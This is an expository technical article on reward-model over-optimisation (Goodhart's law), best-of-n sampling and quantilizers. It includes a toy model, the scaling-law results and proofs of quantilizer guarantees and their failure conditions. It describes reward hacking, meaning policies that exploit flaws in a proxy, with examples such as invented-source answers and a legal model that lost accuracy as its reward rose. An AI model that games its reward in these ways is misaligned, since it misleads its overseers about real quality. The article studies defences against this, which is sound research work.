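# Quantilizers, conservative objectives and reward-model ensembles as defences against over-optimising a proxy

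## What goes wrong when a proxy is optimised

Over-optimisation happens when a system pursues a measurable proxy for a goal so hard that it starts to do worse on the goal itself. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. It matters for artificial intelligence because designers can seldom write down what they want in a form that a machine can compute. Instead, they write or train a score, and the machine searches for whatever scores well. Proposed defences against the harm this search can do include quantilizers, which sample from the best fraction of a trusted distribution; pessimistic objectives, which optimise a lower bound on reward; and reward-model ensembles, which combine several scores for the same answer.

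Let V be the true objective, which is what the designers want but the system cannot measure directly. Let U be the proxy, the score that the system optimises instead. The hidden cost of an action is c = U − V, the amount by which the proxy overstates its worth. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call V − U the proxy gap in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. A base distribution is a trusted distribution over actions, such as the behaviour of human demonstrators or of a language model before reinforcement learning. A base distribution that is itself a model is also called a reference policy, where a policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to actions.

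As a toy example, suppose a language model gives three kinds of answer to questions. Ninety per cent are ordinary (U = 0, V = 0), nine per cent are good (U = 2, V = 2), and one per cent are exploits (U = 3, V = −10), which score well because of a flaw in the proxy. An exploit might be a fluent, confident reply based on an invented source. The hidden cost is 13 for exploits and zero for the other answers. The base policy averages U = 0.21 and V = 0.08. U equals V for 99 per cent of its answers, but a maximiser, which always gives the answer with the highest U, gives only exploits and gets V = −10.

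### Training a reward model and searching against it

For language models the proxy is usually a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single numerical score. Engineers train it on comparisons in which a person, or another model, marks the better of two answers to the same prompt. They assume that these choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring answer i to answer j is 1/(1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)), where r_i and r_j are the answers' scores. They adjust the network to maximise the probability that this formula gives the recorded choices. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary.

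A reward model learns from the kinds of answer its annotators compared and extrapolates to other kinds. According to Wang and colleagues, strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that are barely represented in the training data, where superficial marks of quality dominate the score. In the toy case, only about two in a hundred random pairs would contain an exploit, so the model would get little evidence that exploits are bad.

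The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the base policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. The language model does not change. In the toy case, best-of-n returns an exploit if any of the n draws is one, which has probability 1 − 0.99^n. It returns an ordinary answer only if all n draws are ordinary, which has probability 0.9^n. Otherwise it returns a good answer.

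| | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Average U | Average V | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy (n = 1) | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Best of 6 | 53.1% | 41.0% | 5.9% | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| Best of 10 | 34.9% | 55.6% | 9.6% | 1.40 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 3.5 |
| Best of 100 | 0.0% | 36.6% | 63.4% | 2.63 | −5.6 | 3.14 | 40.7 |
| Maximiser | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | −10 | 4.61 | 99 |

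The proxy score rises with every row of the table. The true objective peaks at n = 6 and falls below the base policy's level by n = 12. At first, selection mostly replaces ordinary answers with good ones, and this gain outweighs the harm from the few extra exploits. Once the ordinary answers run out, exploits start to displace the good answers.

The last two columns measure how far each policy has moved from the base. Both are calculated from the density ratio, which is an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the base distribution. For best-of-6 the ratio is 0.59 for ordinary answers, 4.6 for good ones and 5.9 for exploits. For the maximiser it is 100 on exploits, because the base policy gives them one time in a hundred. KL divergence is the average, under the new policy, of the logarithm of this ratio. For best-of-6 that is 0.531 × log 0.59 + 0.410 × log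 4.56 + 0.059 × log 5.85, or about 0.45 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Chi-squared divergence is the average squared ratio under the base distribution, minus one. For best-of-6 that is 0.9 × 0.59² + 0.09 × 4.56² + 0.01 × 5.85² − 1, or about 1.5. Squaring gives large ratios much more weight than taking the logarithm does, so the maximiser has a chi-squared divergence of 99 but a KL divergence of only 4.6.

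Neither number contains any information about V. A policy that produces exploits a fifth of the time and otherwise keeps the base policy's proportions has a KL divergence of 0.43 from the base, slightly less than that of best-of-6, yet its average V is −1.85. Chi-squared divergence does separate the two, at 3.6 for this policy and 1.5 for best-of-6.

Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning changes the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lays out the usual loop: the policy samples answers, the reward model scores them, the reference policy supplies a KL penalty, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates the policy under an objective that clips each step. The loop then repeats from the updated policy, so small changes accumulate. The KL penalty turns the target into average U − λ × KL, where λ sets how heavily distance from the reference policy is penalised. The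 policy that maximises this target multiplies the base probability of each answer by e^(U/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one. With a large λ it hardly moves, and as λ shrinks it approaches the maximiser. The same distance incurs the same penalty whether the policy moves towards good answers or towards exploits. In the toy case, the odds of an exploit against a good answer start at one to nine, and any finite λ multiplies them by e^(1/λ), which is always more than one.

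### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) imagine a regulator who cannot act on the goal directly and so allows only states of the world in which some metric exceeds a threshold. They describe four mechanisms by which the relationship between the metric and the goal can then break down.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when a metric equals the goal plus random error, because selecting for high values of the metric also selects for large errors. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone. The team will be better than average, but worse than the players' height would suggest.

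Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves into a region where the old relationship between the metric and the goal no longer holds. The metric may have been a rough fit that was good enough in the ordinary range, or the world may work differently at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it was designed to measure. The exploits in the toy case are also examples of extremal Goodhart.

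In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. For example, a teacher who rewrites the grades raises the metric without changing how much the students have learned.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. In a story from colonial India, which Manheim and Garrabrant call "supposed", the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

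Limiting how hard the system selects most directly addresses the extremal form. If the proxy fails only in cases that trusted behaviour rarely reaches, a system that stays close to trusted behaviour will rarely reach them either, even if nobody knows in advance which cases they are. Demski and Garrabrant recommend limited selection for this form in particular, though they also ask where a trusted distribution would come from. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, a forum post, goes further, treating both regressional and extremal failures as over-optimisation mistakes that people ought to be able to avoid.

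The case for limiting optimisation is much weaker for regressional error. When signal and noise are independent and normally distributed, the option with the highest score is still the best bet, and stopping early only forgoes gains. Discounting the score, as a Bayesian estimate does, is more helpful. However, this depends heavily on the assumption about the noise. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful, and find that long tails favour Goodhart's law. So ordinary error can be a reason to stop optimising even when there is no broken region or adversary.

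Limiting optimisation does not correct a causal mistake. It may reduce the damage, since extreme interventions can do more harm than moderate ones, but a teacher who alters only a few grades still has not taught the students anything. Limits can help against adversaries that arise within the search, because a shallower search is less likely to find the harmful candidates that any large space of plans contains. But an outside adversary who knows the metric can fill the base distribution itself with bad options, and staying close to it then offers no protection. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the four forms tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimisation power increases, so success at one level is weak evidence of success at the next.

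### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

People who trained language models had often seen over-optimisation, but collecting enough human labels to measure it in detail was too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labeller with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used this gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised a GPT-3 policy against each proxy, once by best-of-n and once by PPO without a KL penalty, and recorded the proxy and gold scores along the way.

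The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold score R then followed two curves:

- for best-of-n, R = d(α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d).

Here α measures the initial gain in score per unit of distance and β measures how fast the gains shrink, and each method has its own values. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and turns down more slowly, because log d grows more slowly than d. The team chose the best-of-n form from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They trust the reinforcement learning curve less near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

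These distances come from the formula KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, which assumes that no two answers tie. The toy case has only three possible scores, so answers tie, and its distance for n = 6 is 0.45 instead of 0.96.

Larger reward models did better. As their size increased, β fell smoothly for both methods, and α hardly changed for reinforcement learning, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but the pattern was less regular. Below roughly 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were scarcely better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Only two policy sizes were compared, so this is weak evidence of a trend.

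Two further results matter for any defence that works by limiting distance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be too loose for another. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but not the gold score, and the penalty acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this last finding could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

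"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also relates the curves to the four forms of Goodhart's law. If the proxy differed from the gold score only by independent normal noise, the gold score would never fall as the proxy score rose, so such noise cannot explain the fall. The paper attributes the regressional loss to the α term, as the difference between the slope of the proxy score and the initial slope of the gold score, and attributes most of β to extremal Goodhart. It says the experiments probably did not capture adversarial Goodhart at all, because the models were too weak for it, and cautions against extrapolating the curves to systems that are strong enough. The experiments also cannot show whether the gold model's labels match what people want, since they only compare the proxy with those labels.

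### What later work has confirmed and revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula for this curve also fits results from methods that train a policy directly from comparisons, with no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, and the formula fitted them with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence.

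The most important revision concerns data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive one from a simplified model in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Each answer has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any prompt, and the system learns from M comparisons. They prove that no policy within KL divergence K of the base policy can beat it by more than σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

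The bound has two parts, one set by the budget K and the other by the data. They show that the budget limits the gain to at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The best choice of t gives σ√(2K), which accounts for the square root that Gao and colleagues had found by fitting. The data limit the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about any others. The system can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those compared, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. They advise letting K grow at the same rate as log(pM), because a smaller budget leaves information unused and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

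Their experiment updates the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they took the highest gold score that best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxies, trained on noiseless labels, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxies marginally better than √log M. The evidence is therefore strong for slow, logarithmic growth but weaker for the square root. Either way the returns are small, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by about 40%.

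The theorem explains why the true reward has a limit better than why it falls. In the construction that attains the bound, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the data. The expected true reward then equals the expected proxy reward, so further optimisation never lowers it. A trained network is not the best possible estimate, and its errors make the true reward fall as optimisation continues.

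How soon performance starts to fall varies a good deal. *Better Call Reward* (2026) follows a legal reasoning model through reinforcement learning. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 0.500 to 0.333. By the end of training, the model cited more, wrote longer answers and sounded more like a lawyer. On a larger pool of 320 examples, it got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only about 0.007, far below the range in which Gao and colleagues saw their peaks. Training code often averages KL divergence per token, so the figures may not be directly comparable, but a low logged value clearly did not rule out a loss of accuracy. A comparable law does not seem to exist yet for reward models that write out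 a judgement before scoring. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold scores against KL divergence for several sizes of policy and reward model, but its captions state that no KL law is fitted.

Whether the peak can be found in advance is disputed. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the breaking point cannot be located beforehand, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. The rule of Aouad and colleagues does not refute this, because it fixes only how fast the budget should grow with the data, and in their experiments they found each peak by reading off the gold score. The toy case supports Maier and colleagues. If exploits were really worth 3, as their score suggests, instead of −10, the average V would climb without a peak, but every figure for U, KL divergence and chi-squared divergence in the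 table would stay the same. Someone who sees only the proxy therefore cannot tell the two cases apart.

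## Quantilizers: sampling from the best fraction of a trusted distribution

The proxy alone cannot show which high-scoring answers are exploits, but a system can still limit the damage if it never gives any answer much more often than trusted behaviour would. A quantilizer does this by sampling at random from the top fraction of a trusted base distribution, ranked by the proxy. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), first described it in a September 2015 post. Her paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, followed in 2016 at the AI, Ethics, and Society workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

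In the paper's abstract, which MIRI's *New paper* reproduces, Taylor imagines a system whose task is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. Profit is the proxy, and it doesn't account for the harm a crash would do. Human traders seldom cause crashes, so a system that chooses among the trades people might plausibly make, favouring the profitable ones, should seldom cause them either, even if its goal doesn't mention them.

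### How a quantilizer chooses

Given a base distribution, a proxy U and a number q between 0 and 1, a q-quantilizer does three things:

1. It ranks the possible actions by U, or by expected U if their outcomes are uncertain.
2. It keeps actions from the top of the ranking until they account for a fraction q of the base distribution's probability.
3. It picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

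The fraction q is a share of the base policy's probability, not of the number of different actions. In the toy case, a 0.1-quantilizer keeps the exploits (1 per cent of the base policy's answers) and the good answers (9 per cent), and drops the ordinary ones. It gives a good answer nine times out of ten and an exploit once.

D(a) is the probability of action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer. Q(a) is D(a)/q for actions above the cut-off and 0 for actions below it. If the cut-off falls partway through an action's probability, that action gets the remaining probability needed for Q to sum to one. Actions with the same score are ordered arbitrarily.

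At q = 1, the quantilizer keeps every action and so imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it keeps only the highest-scoring action that the base distribution can produce. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) therefore treats imitation and optimisation as the two extremes of one method. Even when q is close to 0, the quantilizer is more constrained than an ordinary maximiser, because it can never take an action to which the base distribution gives zero probability.

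### The limit on hidden cost

The proof of the main guarantee takes two lines. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every a. If the hidden cost c(a) is never negative, multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_D[c]/q,

where E_Q and E_D are averages under the quantilizer and the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore incurs at most 10 times the base distribution's expected hidden cost, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. Since V = U − c, the true objective also has a floor:

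E_Q[V] ≥ E_Q[U] − E_D[c]/q.

The proof does not depend on which actions carry the cost. The limit on cost holds for any ranking, even if the proxy was designed to put the worst actions first. It does require that the cost is never negative, which means that the proxy may overrate actions but not underrate them. Carey extends the result to proxies that underrate actions by at most m, which lowers the floor by m(1 − q)/q.

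The same limit applies to the probability of any single kind of disaster. Let c be 1 for actions that cause the disaster and 0 for all others. The expected value of c is the chance of the disaster, and the quantilizer can raise that chance by a factor of at most 1/q. MIRI gives the example of a system that tries to reduce cancer rates by making some other terminal illness more common. If one human plan in a million did this, a 0.01-quantilizer would have a chance of at most 1 in 10,000 of choosing such a plan.

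This also answers an objection to satisficing, the older idea of accepting any option that is good enough. A satisficer is allowed to build a maximiser and hand the task over to it, and might do so because that is a very effective way to get a good enough result. A quantilizer can also delegate to a maximiser, but at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If the people behind the base distribution almost never delegate this way, the quantilizer will rarely do it, however high the proxy score.

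For the toy case, the base policy's average hidden cost is 0.01 × 13 = 0.13, and the quantilizers come out as follows.

| q | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Average U | Limit on hidden cost (0.13/q) | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 80% | 18% | 2% | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 0.20 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 2.10 | 1.30 | 0.80 |
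| 0.05 | 0% | 80% | 20% | 2.20 | 2.60 | −0.40 |
| 0.02 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2.50 | 6.50 | −4.00 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | 13.00 | −10.00 |

The average V peaks at 0.80, above the 0.23 that best-of-n reached at n = 6. But a quantilizer is as bad as a maximiser if q is too small. Lowering q from 0.10 to 0.02 raises the average U by only 0.40 and lowers the average V by 4.80.

In every row, the average V equals the guaranteed minimum. For q = 0.10, that minimum is 2.10 − 1.30 = 0.80. The toy case is a worst case because all the hidden cost falls on the exploits, which have the highest scores and so are the first answers to become 1/q times as likely. Most other ways of spreading the cost across answers would give a higher average V. If every answer had the same hidden cost of 0.13, the base average would not change, but the 0.1-quantilizer would have an average V of 1.97.

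### Why no other policy has a better guarantee

Taylor proved that no policy offers the same protection as a quantilizer with a higher proxy score, although many other policies also limit how far they depart from the base distribution. She first works out the worst that can happen under a given policy, and then finds the policy with the highest proxy score for a given worst case.

Suppose the designers know only that the hidden cost is never negative and averages k under the base distribution. For any policy P, let t be its largest density ratio and a* the action where it reaches that ratio. The policy's expected cost is highest when all the hidden cost falls on a*. To keep the base average at k, the cost of a* must then be k/D(a*), so the policy's expected cost is P(a*) × k/D(a*), which is tk. No other assignment of costs can be worse, because a policy that makes no action more than t times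 as likely can never incur more than t times the base expected cost. For a given k, the worst case therefore depends only on the largest density ratio.

Among policies that make no action more than 1/q times as likely as the trusted distribution does, the q-quantilizer has the highest average U. Suppose a policy gives some probability to one action while a higher-scoring action is still below its cap. Moving probability from the first to the second raises the average U and still respects the cap. Once no such move is left, every action at the top of the ranking is at its cap and every action further down has no probability, which is the definition of a q-quantilizer.

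A policy that can take an action outside the base distribution has an infinite density ratio there, so it has no guarantee. Carey points out that this affects a common way of mixing imitation with optimisation, which is to choose the single action with the highest weighted sum of proxy score and similarity to the demonstrations. If actions vary continuously, as a robot's joint movements do, any single action has a base probability of zero, so the possible loss is unlimited however much weight the designers put on similarity. This particular objection does not apply to policies that stay spread out over many actions, such as the KL-penalised policy described earlier.

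Optimality here means having the best worst-case guarantee when nothing is known about which actions incur the cost. Designers who know something about this can do better. In the toy case, a designer who could recognise exploits would remove them, always give good answers and get an average V of 2. The theorem is useful when designers can vouch for ordinary behaviour but cannot describe what might be wrong with unusual behaviour.

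### A second derivation, from the proxy's average error

In January 2016 Taylor arrived at the same rule from a different starting point. Suppose that U estimates V with an average absolute error of at most k under the base distribution, and that nothing else is known about V. The agent either chooses a policy or does nothing, which has a value of zero. An adversary then chooses V, within the limit on average error, to make the agent's result as bad as possible.

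The adversary has no reason to set V above U for any action, because this would use up permitted error and help the agent. The hidden cost c = U − V is therefore never negative, and its base average is at most k. This is the same problem as in the optimality proof. If a policy's largest density ratio is t, the highest average V it can guarantee is E_P[U] − tk, so the best policy for any given t is a quantilizer. The agent picks the q with the highest guaranteed average and acts only if that average is above zero.

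The first derivation has to assume that the hidden cost is never negative. In the second, this follows from the adversary's choice, but the derivation needs a limit on the absolute error. A limit on the net error would not be enough, because large underestimates could cancel out equally large overestimates.

The adversary also helps explain why a quantilizer chooses at random. If a system always takes the same action, the adversary can put the entire hidden cost on it, and the rarer that action is under the base distribution, the larger the cost can be. If the system instead spreads its probability over the whole top fraction, the adversary gains nothing by targeting one action in it over another. A quantilizer is optimising quite strictly, even though it may look like an agent that is merely trying less hard, because it maximises a lower bound on V. This makes it closely related to the pessimistic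 objectives that later researchers applied to reward models.

### Choosing q

In both derivations, q must be worked out from k, the average hidden cost or error under the base distribution. The toy case shows how. In a hundred answers in the base policy's proportions, the ten with the highest proxy scores are nine good answers and one exploit, and their scores total 9 × 2 + 3 = 21. The hundred answers have a total hidden cost of 13, and in the worst case all of it falls on those ten. Their total value is then 21 − 13 = 8, an average of 0.8.

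Keeping an eleventh answer would lower the average to 0.73, because ordinary answers score 0. Dropping one of the good answers would reduce the total to 6 across nine answers, an average of 0.67. So q = 0.10 has the highest floor. In general, an answer is worth keeping if its proxy score is higher than the average value the quantilizer can guarantee without it.

The right q can change abruptly with k. In the toy case, q = 0.10 has the best floor for any k between 0.01 and 0.21. If k is above 0.21, the hidden cost could cancel out everything the base policy appears to achieve. Imitation then has the best floor, but even that floor is negative, and on Taylor's second account the agent should do nothing.

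Underestimating k is more dangerous. Suppose the designers believe that k is 0.005, perhaps because they have checked a few dozen answers and found nothing wrong. The calculation now favours q = 0.01, with an apparent floor of 3 − 0.005/0.01 = 2.5, but the quantilizer will produce only exploits and its average V will be −10. This mistake would be easy to make, because a random sample of 50 answers from the base policy has a 61 per cent chance of containing no exploits. The designers therefore don't need to find the exploits in advance to use the guarantee, but they do need a reliable upper limit on how much harm the base policy does, including rare harm.

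### Best-of-n as a rough quantilizer

A language model can act as a quantilizer by drawing N answers from its base policy, scoring them all, and returning one at random from the best qN. This doesn't require calculating the base distribution D, and it stays within the 1/q cap for any N that makes qN a whole number. An answer a appears N × D(a) times among the draws on average, and each draw is returned with a probability of at most 1/(qN). The chance of returning a is therefore at most D(a)/q.

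Best-of-n is the same procedure with only one answer in the top group, so N = n and q = 1/n. Best-of-n therefore never makes an answer more than n times as likely as the base policy does, and its expected hidden cost is at most n times that of the base policy. Best-of-10 has the same limit on expected hidden cost as a 0.1-quantilizer, but it makes poorer use of that limit, as the toy case shows.

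| Procedure | Average U | Average V |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 1.40 | 0.16 |
| Random choice from the best 10 of 100 | 1.86 | 0.56 |
| Random choice from the best 100 of 1,000 | 2.02 | 0.72 |
| Exact quantilizer, q = 0.10 | 2.10 | 0.80 |

The difference comes from chance variation between batches. A batch of ten answers contains one from the top tenth of the base distribution on average, but 35 per cent of batches contain none, and in those cases best-of-10 returns an answer from below the top tenth. Batches that contain two or three do not make up for this, because best-of-10 returns only one answer. In larger batches, the share of answers from the top tenth stays closer to ten per cent.

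*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) contains an exact formula for this distribution. It treats each draw as a random number between 0 and 1 that marks its place in the ranking, so best-of-n returns the answer with the largest of n such numbers. The largest number is below F with probability F^n. If ties are negligible, an answer that outscores a fraction F of the base policy's answers therefore has a density ratio of nF^(n−1). For n = 10, the ratio is 10 at the top of the ranking, 3.9 at the edge of the top tenth, and 1 at about the 77th percentile. A 0.1-quantilizer has a ratio of 10 throughout the top tenth and 0 elsewhere.

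The ratio depends only on an answer's rank, so samples from the base policy are enough to estimate it. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses this fact to estimate best-of-n's performance from previously collected answers, but notes that plugging the observed rank into the formula generally gives a biased estimate when the sample is finite.

Best-of-10 also does worse than a quantilizer that selects less strictly. A quantilizer with q = 0.15 has the same average U as best-of-10 (1.40) but a higher average V (0.53), because it gives fewer exploits (6.7 per cent of answers, compared with 9.6 per cent) and more good answers.

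However, a method with a higher guaranteed minimum can still have a lower average. At q = 0.02 the quantilizer's average V is −4, while best-of-50 averages −2.75 despite its slightly lower guaranteed minimum of −4.12. The quantilizer makes exploits 50 times as likely, the most that the cap allows, and best-of-50 makes them about 40 times as likely. When exploits are at the very top of the ranking and q is already too small, best-of-n does less harm despite being less efficient.

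Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge best-of-n more favourably because they measure success by win rate instead of average reward. A policy's win rate is the probability that its answer is truly better than one from the reference policy, with ties counting as half. They argue that win rate suits reward models better because the training data consist of comparisons, which may not define a meaningful numerical reward. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal by this measure, provided that the reward model seldom misjudges pairs of typical answers.

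This does not contradict Taylor's theorem, which concerns the average of V. The win rate and the average can disagree sharply when a few answers are very bad, because a disastrous answer counts as only one loss in the win rate. In the toy case, the win rate of best-of-n peaks at 72 per cent at n = 18, where the average V has already fallen to −0.29. Win rates are a sensible measure for tasks such as creative writing, where a poor answer does little harm, but they are much less suitable for the rare and serious harms that quantilizers are meant to guard against.

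To prevent over-optimisation at large n, Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that penalises a policy for the probability it places beyond a chosen density ratio M. They prove that its performance does not decline as the number of draws grows. A quantilizer with q = 1/M never incurs the penalty, because its density ratios never exceed M. The sampling version of a quantilizer has a similar advantage over plain best-of-n, in which drawing more answers also makes selection stronger. A quantilizer keeps q fixed as N grows, so extra computation brings it closer to the exact quantilizer without raising the cap on its density ratios.

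The main practical drawback is the number of draws required. Finding one answer from the top millionth of the base distribution takes about a million draws on average. This is a serious limitation if the task needs plans that the base policy would almost never produce.

Training a network to act as a quantilizer would avoid the repeated sampling. Carey ranks human demonstrations by proxy score and trains a network to imitate only the top fraction. But the guarantee applies to the exact quantilizer, and a trained network only approximates it from a limited set of demonstrations. If the network sometimes does things that no demonstrator would do, its density ratio for those actions is infinite and the guarantee no longer covers it. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one participant described how to train a quantilizer as an open problem. LessWrong likewise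 presents the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design engineers could build.

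## Conditions under which quantilizers fail

A theorem limits a quantilizer's hidden harm, so the limit can fail only if one of the theorem's premises is false. Some of these premises are hard to satisfy. The proxy must not underrate actions by much, the base distribution must be both safe and useful, and the system must make only a single choice.

### Proxies that underrate some actions

Suppose a call centre scores its clerks by the number of calls they resolve per hour. Human clerks occasionally spend twenty minutes talking a customer out of sending money to a fraudster, even though this earns them a poor score. A quantilizer that keeps only the top tenth of their behaviour, ranked by calls per hour, never does this. The long call has a negative hidden cost because it was worth more than its score.

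Carey examines what happens to the guarantee in such cases. He defines a robust reward problem as a set of actions, an explicit reward U, a distribution D of human demonstrations and a set of possible implicit rewards. The true objective is the explicit reward plus one of the implicit rewards, but the agent doesn't know which. Hidden cost is the negative of this implicit reward. The demonstrations are "k-adequate" if the hidden cost averages at most k under D. The idea is that teachers who leave something out of their instructions should still show it in their behaviour. The agent looks for the policy with the best worst case, and which policy that is depends on what the designers know about the proxy's errors.

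| What the designers know | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average V |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy underrates no action by more than m | Quantilizer | E_Q[U] − k/q − m(1 − q)/q |
| The proxy overrates no action by more than C, but may underrate actions without limit | Maximiser or imitator, whichever has the higher guarantee | max U − C, or E_D[U] − k |
| Nothing about the size of the errors in either direction | Imitator | E_D[U] − k |

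Even a small m can remove the quantilizer's advantage. In the toy case, the floor for q = 0.10 is 0.80 − 9m, which equals the imitator's floor of 0.08 when m = 0.08. In the worst case for that m, every ordinary and good answer is worth 0.08 more than its score. These small benefits offset harm from exploits in the base average, so an exploit's hidden harm can be 20.9 instead of 13 while k stays at 0.13. If m is any larger, imitation has a higher floor than every other quantilizer.

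If designers can cap the hidden cost of each action at C but cannot limit hidden benefits, quantilizing is a poor compromise between imitation and maximisation. A maximiser is guaranteed at least its score minus C. A quantilizer has a lower score, and an adversary can still put a cost of C on every action the quantilizer favours, then restore the base average by adding hidden benefits to the actions it drops. With C = 13 in the toy case, the maximiser's guarantee is −10 and the 0.1-quantilizer's is −10.9, while imitation's is much better, at 0.08. With C = 1, the maximiser has the best guarantee, at 2, and the quantilizer's is 1.1. Carey proves that no policy can have a better guarantee than the better of the two extremes. Any policy is a mixture of imitation and some other distribution, and the adversary can hold its result to a weighted average of the imitator's guarantee and a value no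 higher than the maximiser's.

If there is no limit on how harmful or beneficial an action can be, any departure from imitating D can be arbitrarily bad. A policy that differs from D must make some action more common and another less common. The adversary can assign a huge harm to the first action and a benefit to the second that keeps the average under D unchanged. The policy then gets more of the harm and less of the benefit than D does.

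Taylor's second derivation partly addresses this problem, because its limit on the average absolute error stops hidden benefits from cancelling out hidden harms. The k/q limit then holds even if individual errors can be arbitrarily large in either direction. In the worst case for m = 0.08, the average absolute error is 0.29, so designers who knew it was at most 0.13 could rule that case out.

However, the designers now have to vouch that the demonstrators do little unrecorded good as well as little unrecorded harm, which the call centre could not do. This is even harder for broad, open-ended work, where an action may have far-reaching consequences that the score does not measure. The premise is more plausible for a narrow task in which the score and the demonstrations together capture nearly everything that matters.

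A quantilizer's guarantee requires hidden costs to have a finite average under the base distribution, but single costs can be unbounded, contrary to a reader's comment on the forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. Without a limit on single costs, however, checking a sample of actions is an even less reliable way to estimate that average.

### A base distribution that is safe and useful

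The toy quantilizer does well because good answers outnumber exploits by nine to one in the top tenth of the ranking. Suppose instead that the base policy never gave good answers, and that 99 per cent of its answers were ordinary and 1 per cent were exploits. The average V would then be −0.1/q for every q from 1 down to 0.01, so any q below 1 would do worse than imitation. Changing q cannot fix this, because the fault lies in a proxy that gives high scores only to harmful answers.

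Even when good actions exist, the quantilizer keeps many mediocre actions if q is too large, and a large share of the actions it keeps are harmful if q is too small. One alternative is to choose at random among actions that score within some percentage of the maximum. This makes mediocre actions less likely, but it is more likely to leave only harmful ones. In the toy case, only exploits score within 10 per cent of the maximum. The rule also loses the fixed cap on density ratios, because the designers don't know in advance how much of the base distribution's probability lies above the cut-off.

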